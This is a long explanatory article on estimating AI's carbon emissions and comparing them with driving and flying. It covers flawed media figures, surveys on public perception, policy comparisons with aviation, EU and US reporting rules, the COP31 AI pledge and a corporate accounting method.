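It is unclear how hard the sites would run, because "fully operational" could mean either that every building is finished or that every server runs at full power all year. The newspaper *Al Bayan* printed a longer Arabic version of the analysis, *انبعاثات مراكز البيانات الأمريكية تعادل 24 مليون سيارة سنوياً* (2026). It lists the sources, including utilities' filings and data from the research companies S&P and DC Byte, but gives neither the sites' combined capacity nor a load factor.

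Working backwards shows what a reader would need to know. At EPA's US average of 373 grams per kilowatt-hour, the emissions correspond to

101.5 million tonnes ÷ 0.373 tonnes per MWh ≈ 272 million MWh, or 272 TWh

which is an average load of 31 gigawatts. If the 60 sites have a combined capacity of about 31 gigawatts, the analysis assumes full output all year. If they have about 54 gigawatts, it assumes the 58 per cent load that Guidi and colleagues used for existing sites. Should the analysis assume full output and the sites run at 58 per cent, they would emit 59 million tonnes, equal to about 14 million cars.

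The electricity use also casts doubt on the timing. Xie and colleagues expect all the world's AI data centres to use about 250 TWh in 2030, but the 60 sites alone would use more than that. Either the companies will finish many of them after 2030 or one of the two estimates is far off. The sites will also run ordinary cloud services, so not all of their emissions will come from AI.

The assumed power supply probably matters less than the load. Three quarters of the utilities that serve the projects are planning or building new gas plants, according to the Arabic version, and a third of those with coal plants have postponed closing them. A modern gas plant emits roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, so supplying all 60 sites with new gas power would raise the total only to about 109 million tonnes, though more coal would raise it further.

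The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told the Financial Times that the total was "a reasonable ballpark estimate" and a relatively small fraction of the sector's emissions. Later versions sounded more certain. Werner's article for the car website Jalopnik, which credits the Financial Times by way of CNET, gave the same number but described the planned sites as data centres "under construction" and changed "could" to "will".

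One attempt to correct the claim introduced a new error. The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* attributes the figure of 24 million cars to a misreading of the study by Xiao and colleagues, suggesting that someone mistook its low estimate of 24 million tonnes for a number of cars. Marshall (2025), in *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*, confirms that the study's equivalent was 5 to 10 million cars. But the figure did not come from that study, which was already nine months old. The 101.5 million tonnes cited in Werner's article would have pointed to the right source. The Next Web is correct, though, that companies do not build everything they announce.

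Estimates based on permits need similar care, because a permit sets a maximum and a plant may emit much less. Gizmodo reports that the Stargate project in Texas and New Mexico could emit more than 24 million tons of CO2 a year and that a Microsoft project in Texas could emit 11.5 million, but notes that these are the amounts the companies have permission to emit.

A Bloomberg analysis reported by Fortune is clearer about operating rates. It estimates that 99 proposed gas plants for data centres would emit 318 million tonnes a year "if run at industry-standard rates". The estimate assumes that developers build all 99 plants, but not that the plants run constantly at full output.

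When an article offers several equivalents for one total, readers can also check them against each other. The Associated Press reports that the 403 sites in the Harvard study emitted 25.7 million tonnes, more than Denmark. In the same article, Francesca Dominici, the study's senior author, compares the total to the emissions of "an entire state like Michigan". Michigan emits about 150 million tonnes of CO2 a year from energy, roughly six times the study's total, so the comparison with Michigan is wrong, though the one with Denmark may be right.

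### Earlier cases: video streaming and Bitcoin

Similar errors occurred before chatbots became popular. In 2019 news outlets reported an estimate by the Shift Project, a French think tank, that watching half an hour of Netflix emitted as much CO2 as driving four miles, or about 1.6 kilograms. George Kamiya, then an analyst at the IEA, found that part of the error came from confusing bits with bytes, which made the assumed data rate eight times too high. The Shift Project corrected the mistake in 2020.

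Willison (2025) quotes Kamiya's estimate that an hour of streaming in 2019 typically used 0.12 to 0.24 kWh. At 384 grams per kilowatt-hour, half an hour emits 23 to 46 grams, as much as driving about 90 to 190 metres. The original claim of 1.6 kilograms was therefore 35 to 70 times too high. Converting it into power would have exposed the problem, because emitting that much in half an hour at that carbon intensity takes more than eight kilowatts, several times the draw of an electric oven.

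Willison uses Kamiya's range to calculate that a 0.34 Wh ChatGPT prompt uses as much electricity as 5 to 10 seconds of Netflix. The comparison is easy to check because both activities use electricity, so it doesn't require a carbon intensity figure. But the streaming figure is for 2019 and the prompt figure is for 2025, so the result would change if streaming has become more efficient since 2019.

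Bitcoin's average electricity use per transaction is a very poor estimate of how much electricity a single transaction causes the network to use. Critics often calculate this average by dividing the network's yearly electricity use by its number of transactions. With round numbers of 150 TWh and 150 million transactions, it comes to 1,000 kWh. The division is correct, but one transaction more or less barely changes the total. Miners use electricity to compete for new coins and fees, and the amount they use depends mainly on the price of Bitcoin.

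Dividing AI's total electricity use in 2025 by a year of ChatGPT prompts is wrong for a different reason, which is that ChatGPT prompts account for very little of the total. The result, 94 to 156 Wh per prompt, is therefore hundreds of times Altman's figure. An extra prompt does cause extra computing, unlike an extra Bitcoin transaction, so a figure per prompt is meaningful if it is calculated from the energy used to answer prompts.

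### Eight questions to ask

The first two questions take a minute and catch the largest errors.

1. How much is it for one? Divide the total by the number of prompts, users, cars or flights. This gives 272 grams per conversation for the Paris claim and one page view per user per month for KnownHost's.
2. Could a machine use that much? Convert the result into kilowatt-hours, then into running time or power. A short chat should not occupy a chip for 26 minutes, nor should a film need eight kilowatts.
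3. Which model and which task? "Using ChatGPT" can mean a tweet or a day of agent work, and "training a model" covered a 24,000-fold range in a single study.
4. What is one car or one flight? Look for a year or a lifetime of driving, one passenger or the whole aircraft, and a single or return trip. If the article doesn't specify, divide to find the tonnes behind each unit.
5. Do both figures cover the same stages? Compare fuel burn with power-station emissions, or one life cycle with another. This usually changes the answer by less than a factor of three, so check the energy estimate first.
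6. Has it happened yet? For planned sites, find the capacity, the load factor and the opening date. Treat emissions in a permit as an upper limit.
7. Does the total belong to the activity? All data centres are not AI, and all AI is not chatbots. If one more request or transaction would hardly change the total, the average does not show what that request or transaction causes.
8. Who calculated the number first, and when? Follow the links back until someone shows the inputs, and check for a later correction. If the trail ends at an interview remark or another news story, leave the number out.

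## Presenting a comparison so that readers understand it

A correct comparison can still mislead readers, because many people misjudge the emissions of driving and flying. Most research on this concerns household and travel choices. A few experiments deal with AI, but none appears to have tested whether comparisons with car miles or flights give people a more accurate idea of its footprint.

### How people judge energy and carbon

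*Public perception of energy consumption and savings* (Attari, DeKay and Davidson, 2010) reports a national online survey of 505 people in the United States about the energy used by household, transport and recycling activities. On average, participants' estimates for 15 activities were too low by a factor of 2.8. Attari said in a talk at the Garrison Institute that people slightly overestimate activities that use little energy and greatly underestimate those that use a lot.

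People make similar mistakes about how much their actions affect the climate. In *How well do people understand the climate impact of individual actions?*, Wynes, Zhao and Donner (2020) asked 965 North Americans ranking and trade-off questions. Four in five underestimated the importance of flying, and more than half overestimated the importance of reusable grocery bags, according to UBC Geography, the researchers' department. Few people mentioned air travel when asked for the single most effective action, although *Carbon footprints are hard to understand* (2020) puts a return flight from Los Angeles to Hong Kong at over 4,000 kilograms of CO2e.

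A more recent survey of nearly 3,000 people, described in the University of Geneva's *Why We Overestimate the Positive Impact of Our Actions on the Climate*, had similar results. Scimex's *We’re bad at judging how much we’re helping the environment, study shows* adds that people tend to underestimate the effect of driving less.

If this pattern extends to AI, people will overestimate the emissions of a text prompt and underestimate those of the flight it is compared with. Expressing AI use in flights then corrects their idea of the ratio between the two, but not of the amount emitted. Someone who thinks a flight emits a third of what it does will also put "one flight's worth" of AI use at a third of its true emissions. A second reference point helps, such as a share of the average American's emissions of 18 tonnes a year.

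The form of a ratio can mislead readers too. *The MPG Illusion* (Larrick and Soll, 2008) found that people misjudge fuel savings given in miles per gallon and do better with gallons per 100 miles. Replacing a car that does 15 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.7 gallons every 100 miles. Going from 30 to 40 saves only 0.8 gallons, although the increase in miles per gallon is twice as large.

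"Prompts per mile" has the same flaw. Halving the energy of an agent prompt from 150 to 75 Wh raises the number of prompts that equal a mile of driving from about 7 to 13. Halving the energy of a text prompt from 0.24 to 0.12 Wh adds 4,200 prompts to the mile but saves only 0.12 Wh per prompt, compared with 75 Wh for the agent prompt. Larrick and Soll studied cars, so it is a guess that readers misjudge AI savings in the same way, but giving the miles of driving that equal a year of AI use avoids the problem.

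### What surveys and experiments on AI have found

Americans worry more about the environmental impact of AI than of flying. In July 2026, 53 per cent of 3,424 adults polled were extremely or very concerned about AI's impact, up from 41 per cent in 2025, according to AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38 to 60 per cent. *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026), by EPIC, the University of Chicago institute that co-sponsored the poll, reports that concern was higher for AI than for air travel, meat production or cryptocurrency, and rose significantly only for AI.

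That ranking is the reverse of the order by emissions, at least for flying, since AI emitted 3 to 6 per cent as much CO2 as the world's aircraft in 2025. But the poll measured worry, not estimates of size. People may be thinking of AI's growth or its local effects. For example, 63 per cent were very concerned about data centres' effect on electricity prices. No published survey seems to have asked people to rank AI's footprint against driving or flying.

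Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a different comparison, with the electricity use of whole countries. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none, then asked them to rate AI's effect on the environment from -100 to 100. Two negative texts likened AI's possible electricity use to that of Ireland, the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden, while the positive texts were about saving energy in buildings. People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The negative texts lowered the rating by 29 points, and the positive texts raised it by 21. Whether the text credited a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

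The experiment can't isolate the effect of the comparison, because no group read the same electricity totals without the comparison to countries. The Irish figure was also for a hypothetical case in which Google put AI into every search, using 29.2 TWh a year. The IEA later estimated that replacing every conventional search in the world with a simple AI query would use under 4 TWh. Participants could not have learned this from the text. Those who read any of the four texts rated themselves as slightly less informed about the subject than those who read none.

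Telling people how much energy an AI model uses can change which model they choose. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 participants a choice between a large language model and a smaller, more efficient one. Disclosing energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the small model by more than 12. If 10 per cent would have chosen it anyway, multiplying the odds by 12 would raise the share to 57 per cent. People who chose the small model were less satisfied with it, which Klesel and Messer attribute to a placebo effect.

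Users like familiar equivalents. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, had 89 American computing students use a chatbot with slower, lower-carbon modes. It displayed the savings as plastic bottles, car travel and light bulb use, and the students rated concrete displays above abstract metrics. One query's saving was too small to mean much, so the researchers multiplied it by 1,217 queries a year. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, even that many prompts emit only as much carbon as driving 0.3 miles. The students' preference for concrete displays also doesn't show that such displays make people's estimates more accurate.

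*From Perception to Action* (Patkar, Rani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88.3 per cent of 77 chatbot users misjudged AI's energy use. Intuitive estimates are hard to score, and this test was weak. One question asked how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as a full phone charge. The researchers counted 30 to 40 as correct, but every reported answer was 20, 50, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and nearly half the respondents chose 20 or 50, the two closest values. The 88.3 per cent also matches the share who said that a prompt uses 2, 5 or 10 times as much energy as a Google search, although ten times is close to the researchers' own answer.

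Patkar and colleagues then gave 11 people a chatbot that expressed energy in an everyday unit of their choice, such as phone charges. Participants' self-rated awareness rose over five days, but they also answered daily questions about energy, which alone may have raised it. In a similar trial, *GPTFootprint* (2025), nine young people used a tool that showed the footprint of their ChatGPT queries. Four then asked more questions, four asked fewer and one asked the same number, and the group's weekly total rose from 113 to 134. Neither trial can show whether equivalents change behaviour, because the groups were small and nobody used an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

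### One total, written several ways

Answering ChatGPT prompts emitted about 120,000 tonnes of CO2 a year at the mid-2025 rate, if OpenAI's figures for traffic and energy are right. Every row of the table describes that total correctly.

| Wording | Divide 120,000 tonnes by |
|---|---|
| 300 million miles of driving | 400 g per mile |
| 370,000 passengers flying from New York to Paris | 322 kg per passenger |
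| 26,000 cars on the road for a year | 4.6 tonnes per car |
| 930 aircraft flying from New York to Paris | 129 tonnes per aircraft |
| 66 minutes of the world's air traffic | 950 million tonnes a year |
| 0.013 per cent of aviation's CO2 | 950 million tonnes |
| Half a metre of driving per prompt | 912 billion prompts a year |

A writer can use the first row to alarm readers or the last to reassure them. Dividing by a small quantity gives a large number. Pandelaere and colleagues found in 2011 that differences between products look bigger on a scale with more units, such as when warranties are given in months instead of years. They did not study emissions, but the same effect probably makes "300 million miles" seem larger. The percentage makes the footprint seem smaller, because almost any single product looks negligible beside a worldwide industry.

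In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, the writer Andy Masley objects to comparisons that make AI's emissions sound alarming. He starts with a high estimate of 15,000 tonnes for training GPT-4. Others have equated this with the yearly emissions of 938 Americans, and he calculates that it equals the emissions of 38 full aircraft flying from San Francisco to Australia. Divided among 100 to 200 million weekly users, the total comes to 75 to 150 grams each, about as much as making a CD. He argues that comparing a product used by hundreds of millions of people with one person's flight doesn't help anyone decide whether to use it.

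He is right about that decision. But the per-user figure is misleading for anyone asking how much the industry adds to the world's emissions, because all 15,000 tonnes enter the atmosphere however many users there are.

### Choosing what to say

The reference activity should be one the reader could plausibly change, or an industry of the kind they are asking about. For a commuter, miles of driving are better than flights. Distances like half a metre or 300 million miles are hard to picture, so it helps to count a year of one person's AI use, which for an intensive user of agents comes to about 1,000 miles. A writer should use the same reference throughout an article, because switching units can make one company's emissions look large and another's small.

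Some evidence supports comparing activities with each other. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* describes a 2025 experiment in which one group rated how much 21 personal behaviours help the climate and saw after each rating how accurate it was. Madalina Vlasceanu, one of the researchers, said the team compared the behaviours with one another because people find tonnes of carbon too abstract to remember. Both this group and another that only read the information became more committed to high-impact lifestyle changes. The experiment measured commitment to climate action in general, not understanding of AI.

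When the material covered only personal behaviour, it also made people less likely to commit to collective action such as voting or demonstrating, Stanford reports. A per-prompt figure on its own could have a similar effect by suggesting that AI's total emissions don't matter either. Showing the total beside it guards against this.

Per-prompt charts also don't show how often people do each activity. Belshaw, who worked on a report about AI for Friends of the Earth, complains that Masley's charts put prompts beside things people do far less often, such as downloading a phone app. He adds that companies are building AI into so many products that people can hardly avoid using it. Writers can address the first complaint by giving a yearly footprint for a stated number of prompts, but they can address the second only with a total for the whole industry.

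A comparison should give the range in the same sentence as the central estimate, with both rounded, as in "about 1,000 miles, and plausibly anywhere from 500 to 2,500". "Up to 2,500 miles" is accurate but leaves readers with the least likely number. Leaving out the range makes a guess look like a measurement. Cal Poly Humboldt's *AI Energy Use Fact Sheet* equates a mile in an electric car with exactly 333 chats, assuming 1 Wh per chat. At 0.2 to 0.6 Wh for a short text request, a mile would equal roughly 550 to 1,700 chats.

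Figures for AI also need the name of the model or product and the month when the measurement was made, which may be well before the article was published. Google's median energy use per prompt fell 33-fold in one year, so an undated figure can be badly wrong while people are still quoting it. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley says that the researcher behind the popular claim that one prompt uses a whole bottle of water no longer agrees with it. Writers can avoid presenting old figures as current by using the past tense with a date, as in "a prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025", since the same statement in the present tense may already be false.

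### Rewriting a poor sentence

The headline on Crimmins's article in Fortune amounts to "ChatGPT produces as much CO2 as 260 flights a month." Fixing it takes five changes.

1. **Replace the total.** The original amounts to one page view per user per month, so better wording can't rescue it. Dividing the yearly 120,000 tonnes by twelve gives: "ChatGPT produces about 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a month."

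2. **Say what the number covers and when.** "In mid-2025, answering ChatGPT prompts emitted about 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a month." Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots* cites a later estimate of 3.2 billion queries a day. That would raise the total by 28 per cent, but the dated sentence would still hold.

3. **Give a range.** If OpenAI's 0.34 Wh per prompt is a median, the mean could be 2.7 times as high, as in Garland and Heneghan's model. Allowing for that and for grids between 305 and 515 grams per kilowatt-hour gives: "In mid-2025, answering ChatGPT prompts emitted roughly 8,000 to 35,000 tonnes of CO2 a month."

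4. **Use a reference on the same scale.** "Flights" could mean passengers or aircraft. All the world's aircraft emit about 79 million tonnes a month, so the sentence can end: "or 0.01 to 0.04 per cent of the CO2 from aviation."

5. **Add the single prompt and the main omissions.** A prompt at 0.34 Wh emits as much as driving about half a metre.

The finished version is longer than the headline but fits in a short paragraph:

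> In mid-2025, answering ChatGPT prompts emitted roughly 8,000 to 35,000 tonnes of CO2 a month, or 0.01 to 0.04 per cent of the CO2 from aviation. A typical prompt emitted about as much as driving half a metre in an average American petrol car. These figures leave out training and hardware, and a long session with an AI agent can use as much energy as hundreds of prompts.

A writer with room for only one number in a headline can accurately use either "thousands of tonnes a month" or "less than a thousandth of aviation's emissions". The other belongs in the first paragraph.

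## Using comparisons in policy decisions

AI's CO2 emissions in 2025 were 3 to 6 per cent of aviation's, but a government can't decide which to tackle first from that ratio alone. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whether it comes from a power station or an aircraft, but avoiding it may be far cheaper in one case than in the other. The ratio also doesn't account for how long new equipment will run, how it affects people nearby, or how people benefit from the activities that cause the emissions.

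### Cost and speed of cutting each source

According to IATA's *SAF Production Volumes Still Disappointing* (2026), producers will make about 2.4 million tonnes of sustainable aviation fuel in 2026, only 0.8 per cent of what aircraft burn. Airlines will pay $4.3 billion for it, or about $1,800 a tonne. If ordinary jet fuel costs $700 to $1,000 a tonne and sustainable fuel cuts life-cycle emissions by 80 per cent, avoiding a tonne of CO2e costs roughly $260 to $350. The whole year's supply would avoid only about 7 million tonnes of CO2e.

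The aviation industry's climate plans rely on sustainable aviation fuel for around 65 per cent of future needs, according to IANS's *Sustainable aviation fuel to account for less than 1 pc of fuel* (2026). The fuel's share would have to grow about 80-fold to reach that level. IATA, the airlines' trade association, blames the low share on government policy and oil companies' lack of interest, though it has reason to blame others.

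Power companies already produce electricity from wind, solar, nuclear and hydropower on a large scale, and data centres can run on it without any change to their chips. The extra cost is small compared with what customers pay for AI. The token counts and energy factors in a worked example from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* imply that $100,000 spent on a leading model uses about 12,000 kWh. If reliable clean power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour, it would add about $600 to the bill, or 0.6 per cent. This excludes electricity for training, but even several times that extra cost would be affordable. Fuel makes up roughly a quarter of an airline's costs, so doubling its price would raise fares by a much larger percentage.

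Many American data centre developers are choosing gas because they can get it sooner than a grid connection. Joshi reports that a selection of major US projects is procuring 70 per cent of its power from fossil fuels, 15 per cent from renewables, and the rest from grids that run partly on fossil fuels. Those projects may not be typical, but fossil fuels' share of the planned generation waiting to connect to US grids rose from 26 per cent in August 2024 to 51 per cent two years later.

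Drivers can already replace a petrol car with an electric one, which emits about 109 grams per mile on the average US grid, compared with 400 for the average petrol car. The switch takes time because owners keep their cars for many years.

Gas plants can last longer than cars, which an annual comparison doesn't show. Joshi's figure of 6 million tonnes a year for the 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators that Anthropic ordered is consistent with running them at full output all year, at about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. That equals the annual emissions of 1.3 million cars at EPA's 4.6 tonnes each. Over 25 years at that rate, the generators would emit 150 million tonnes, as much as 2.2 million cars over 15-year lifetimes. If Anthropic needed them only until a grid connection arrived, the total would be far lower. A regulator deciding on a permit therefore needs the expected operating life as well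 as the annual figure.

### Air, water and the grid

CO2 has the same effect wherever it enters the atmosphere, but the nitrogen oxides and fine particles that gas turbines and diesel generators also emit mostly harm people nearby. Two data centres may have identical carbon footprints but very different health risks if one draws power from a distant plant and the other from turbines beside a housing estate. Joshi describes SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, where Anthropic leases capacity, as a major source of local air pollution that residents have strongly contested. Cars and airports also pollute the air around them, so a fair comparison of local harm needs data on who is exposed to which pollutants from all three sources.

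A site with lower carbon emissions can also use more water. De Vries-Gao lists grid factors for two data centres in North Carolina. Electricity for Apple's site in Maiden emits 270 grams per kilowatt-hour and consumes 12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour at the power plants. The figures for Meta's site in Forest City are 460 grams and 3.2 litres. Maiden is better on carbon, but a district short of water might prefer Forest City.

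A data centre also puts demands on the local grid that a flight does not. The IEA says the servers in an AI data centre can repeatedly change their power draw by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Operators are adding batteries to absorb the swings.

The effect of data centres on electricity prices depends on the location. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs, but where supply is tight, the grid needs new plants and lines that other customers may have to help pay for. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites research finding that data centres modestly lowered average US retail prices between 2015 and 2024. Most of that period came before the AI boom, and a national average can hide local increases. The IEA recommends tariffs that allocate upgrade costs fairly, and faster connections for data centres that agree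 to reduce demand when supply is short.

### Claims that AI avoids emissions

Technology companies often say that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes, for example by making factories or power grids more efficient. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) collected prominent claims of this kind and checked the evidence cited for each. Only 26 per cent cited published academic research, 36 per cent cited nothing, and the remaining 38 per cent relied on other support, such as company websites.

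A missing citation doesn't make a claim false, and Joshi, who works in climate advocacy, may have graded some evidence more harshly than another reader would. But the companies are asking the public to accept a definite harm now for a benefit later, so the burden of proof is on them.

His other, more damaging finding is that most of the claims concerned older, specialised AI, such as systems that classify images. He expects most of the growth in energy use to come from generative tools like chatbots, but he found no case of a consumer generative tool producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

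The emissions an AI system saves can justify running that system, but not other AI systems. Suppose route-planning software cut the fuel that aircraft burn by 1 per cent. It would avoid 9.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, equal to between a sixth and a third of AI's emissions in 2025. The software would probably need only a tiny fraction of the world's AI chips, so the saving would be an excellent reason to run it but wouldn't justify building a data centre for generating videos.

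The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) of energy in 2035 if industries overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is 3 per cent of final energy consumption and nearly four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. But it also estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which could cancel the savings.

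*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites modelling by Beath and colleagues in which AI's effect on CO2 emissions by 2040 ranges from an 11 per cent increase to a 1.4 per cent decrease. At today's 38 billion tonnes a year, that is between 4.2 billion tonnes more and 0.5 billion tonnes fewer. Either change would be far larger than the 30 to 56 million tonnes from running AI in 2025. The result depends heavily on climate policy, so a government can't assume that AI alone will bring about the decrease.

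Officials who receive an avoided-emissions claim should ask what would have happened without the AI system and whether anyone measured the saving after installing the system. They should also check for a rebound effect.

### Personal use and the industry's total

Andy Masley and Hannah Ritchie argue that ordinary chatbot use is too small to matter in a personal footprint. The best argument for this is that people have limited attention for climate action. Giving up 100 text prompts a day saves about 3.5 kilograms of CO2 a year, the same as driving nine fewer miles. Anyone who feels they have done their part by avoiding a chatbot may overlook a flight or a gas boiler.

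Critics can reply that not all AI use is "ordinary" anymore. A year of intensive work with agents, such as Hausfather's, emits roughly 434 kilograms, which is worth managing. The argument still holds for text prompts, but it doesn't extend to agents.

De Vries-Gao and Joshi start from the industry's total emissions and their growth. Their strongest point is that companies are choosing sites and power plants now, and no individual can influence those choices by sending fewer prompts. De Vries-Gao wants governments to require companies to disclose where they run AI systems, on what scale and how efficiently. Without such data, he argues, nobody can identify the best ways to cut emissions or tell whether a measure has worked.

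The IEA expects data centres to emit around 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035. This is often considered modest because it is about 2 per cent of the world's power-sector emissions. Cleaning up the rest of the power sector would reduce emissions far more, and would also clean up most of the electricity data centres use. But 350 million tonnes also equals 37 per cent of aviation's present CO2 emissions, a share few people would call negligible.

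Some of Joshi's comparisons go further than the evidence. He writes that, without regulation, growth in AI data centres would cause more emissions in 2035 alone than electric vehicles are expected to avoid over the previous ten years. If an average of 100 million electric cars were on the road in that decade and each avoided 2 tonnes a year, they would avoid 2 billion tonnes in total. Vanderbauwhede's forecast for data centres in 2035, the highest available, is 1.25 billion tonnes. Joshi can still argue for regulating the industry without this claim.

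Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions, so their figures can all be correct. Masley and Ritchie's figures help someone decide whether to use a chatbot, while Joshi's and de Vries-Gao's help a legislator decide whether to regulate the industry. The IEA's percentage shows what share of the power sector's problem comes from data centres.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone treated the questions separately. Forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of more than three, and the choice between them affects how urgent regulation seems. People also disagree about whether AI needs separate rules. A carbon price or a clean-power standard would cover the electricity used by chatbots in the same way as any other electricity. But data centres are new, concentrated and owned by companies that can afford to pay, so governments can set conditions before construction,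 which is much easier than changing millions of existing cars.

The third disagreement is about responsibility. Chatbot prompts account for very little of AI's electricity, so a boycott would save little directly. But user numbers also help companies raise money for new data centres. No one knows how much construction one more subscriber causes, and any estimate would depend on how investors react.

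### How governments report and price emissions

In the EU's emissions trading system, power stations, factories and airlines must hand over one allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the number of new allowances falls each year. A European data centre therefore pays for carbon indirectly, through its electricity price. Long-haul flights from Europe are mostly exempt.

In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to narrow the exemption. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that the system would cover departing flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's centre, and all business jets. The change would start in 2029, according to Euronews' *International flights set to pay carbon costs under EU ETS review* (2026). A scheduled flight from Paris to New York, at 5,830 kilometres, would stay exempt. The proposal would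 also reduce the annual cut in the cap from 4.4 per cent to 3.7 per cent for 2031–2035, and to 1.7 per cent after that. EU governments and the European Parliament still have to negotiate the proposal.

ICAO objected that the extension "would undermine the only globally harmonized measure" for international aviation (Lecca, 2026, *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*). That measure is ICAO's own scheme, CORSIA, under which airlines buy carbon credits for the sector's emissions above a baseline of 85 per cent of the 2019 level. Countries can choose whether to take part until 2027. The scheme puts no price on emissions below the baseline, and airlines can comply by paying for reductions elsewhere while their own emissions grow.

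| Source | What companies must report | Who pays for the carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Flights within Europe | CO2, and non-CO2 effects since 2025 | Airlines, for each tonne |
| Other international flights | Fuel use and CO2 | Airlines, above the CORSIA baseline |
| New cars in the EU | Grams of CO2 per kilometre for each model | Carmakers pay fines if their fleet average is too high |
| Data centres in the EU | Energy and water use, for sites above 500 kilowatts | Power stations, which pass on the cost |
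| Data centres in the US | No federal duty to publish energy use | Power plants, in some states only |

Drivers in the EU are due to start paying a carbon price when they buy petrol and diesel in 2028. In the United States, the EPA has moved to repeal its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

Two data centres with equal footprints can also have different effects on the climate if only one gets its power from plants under an emissions cap. If a new data centre in Germany makes a gas plant burn more fuel, the plant needs more allowances, and someone else covered by the cap must emit less. The extra demand therefore mainly raises the price of allowances rather than total emissions. In an American state without a cap, no one has to make up for the extra emissions. Politicians can weaken the European cap, however, and there is already a proposal to slow its decline.

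The EU's reporting rules for data centres do not separate AI from other computing, and the public sees only combined figures. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that the EU's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, though they may estimate it from computing resources if they haven't measured it. They must provide this documentation to regulators on request but need not publish it, so customers and journalists can't rely on it to check a comparison.

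In the United States, companies mainly choose what to publish about their data centres' electricity use and emissions. In de Vries-Gao's review of eleven companies' latest reports, only Apple and Meta gave both figures for individual data centres, and Apple's emissions figures were market-based only. Amazon reported the highest location-based electricity emissions but not how much electricity it used. Outsiders have to fill such gaps with estimates, such as the 28.3 million US tons (25.7 million tonnes) of carbon dioxide reported in PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026). Airline emissions require far less estimation because airlines keep fuel records.

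### The AI pledge at COP31

Türkiye, the host of the COP31 climate talks, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency, launched a pledge on AI's environmental impact on 16 November 2026. Signatories say they will power AI with more low-emission energy, design and buy it responsibly, support better measurement, and help developing countries use AI for climate action.

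ITU (2026) describes the steps in COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* as "measurable actions", but the pledge calls its objectives "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and says they create no new obligations. Its four shared actions contain no numerical targets. Governments can also choose optional commitments, and two of these would help people make better comparisons. One is to ask AI providers for energy and environmental data, and the other is to publish a national inventory of digital technology's emissions that would eventually include AI.

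*COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) counts 90 endorsements of the pledge at its launch. Only nine came from countries, and South Korea was the only large user of AI among them. Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign, so the companies that run most of the world's AI are missing. allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) gives 80 endorsements and 271 separate commitments.

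Amazon declined to comment on the pledge and pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65 per cent between 2019 and 2030. That target limits emissions per kilowatt-hour, so total emissions would still rise if Amazon used more than 2.9 times as much electricity as in 2019.

*Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), a statement from the environmental research group WRI, gives the main criticism of the pledge in its title. Signatories will review their collective progress at the annual climate talks until 2030, and the pledge stays open until the next talks in late 2027. The pledge's value will depend largely on whether governments make the optional data requests a condition of buying AI services.

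### AI use in a company's accounts

Companies that report emissions from their supply chains already include business flights, and they now need a figure for AI services. California's 2023 climate disclosure law is due to require this reporting from 2027 for companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion. More than a dozen working groups say they are developing AI standards, but companies have not widely adopted any of these standards.

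*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, published in August 2026, offers a provisional method. Its lead author works for Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software. A company that knows only what it spent multiplies the amount by an average for data processing, 0.134 kilograms of CO2e per dollar. One that has token counts calculates:

electricity = (input tokens × energy per input token + output tokens × energy per output token) × PUE

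The default electricity values for large cloud operators are 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens. The company then multiplies the electricity use by the carbon intensity of the grid and adds a share of the emissions from hardware and training. If the provider publishes its own emissions per token, the company uses those figures instead.

The worked example is a small financial company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, using 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens. The table gives location-based results where the method distinguishes them, and converts the results to flights from New York to Paris at 322 kilograms per passenger.

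| Information used | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) | One-way flights |
|---|---|---|
| Amount spent | 13.4 | 42 |
| Total tokens | 9.1 | 28 |
| Input and output tokens, and region | 5.4 | 17 |
| Provider's published figures | 4.5 | 14 |

The two lowest results both start from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt, so they don't independently confirm each other. The method assumes that this prompt is 500 tokens long. The estimate of 5.4 tonnes is the higher of the two mainly because it multiplies by a PUE of 1.45, although Google's figure already includes the data center's energy overhead. Both totals also include about 1.8 tonnes from training, which the paper recommends reporting separately.

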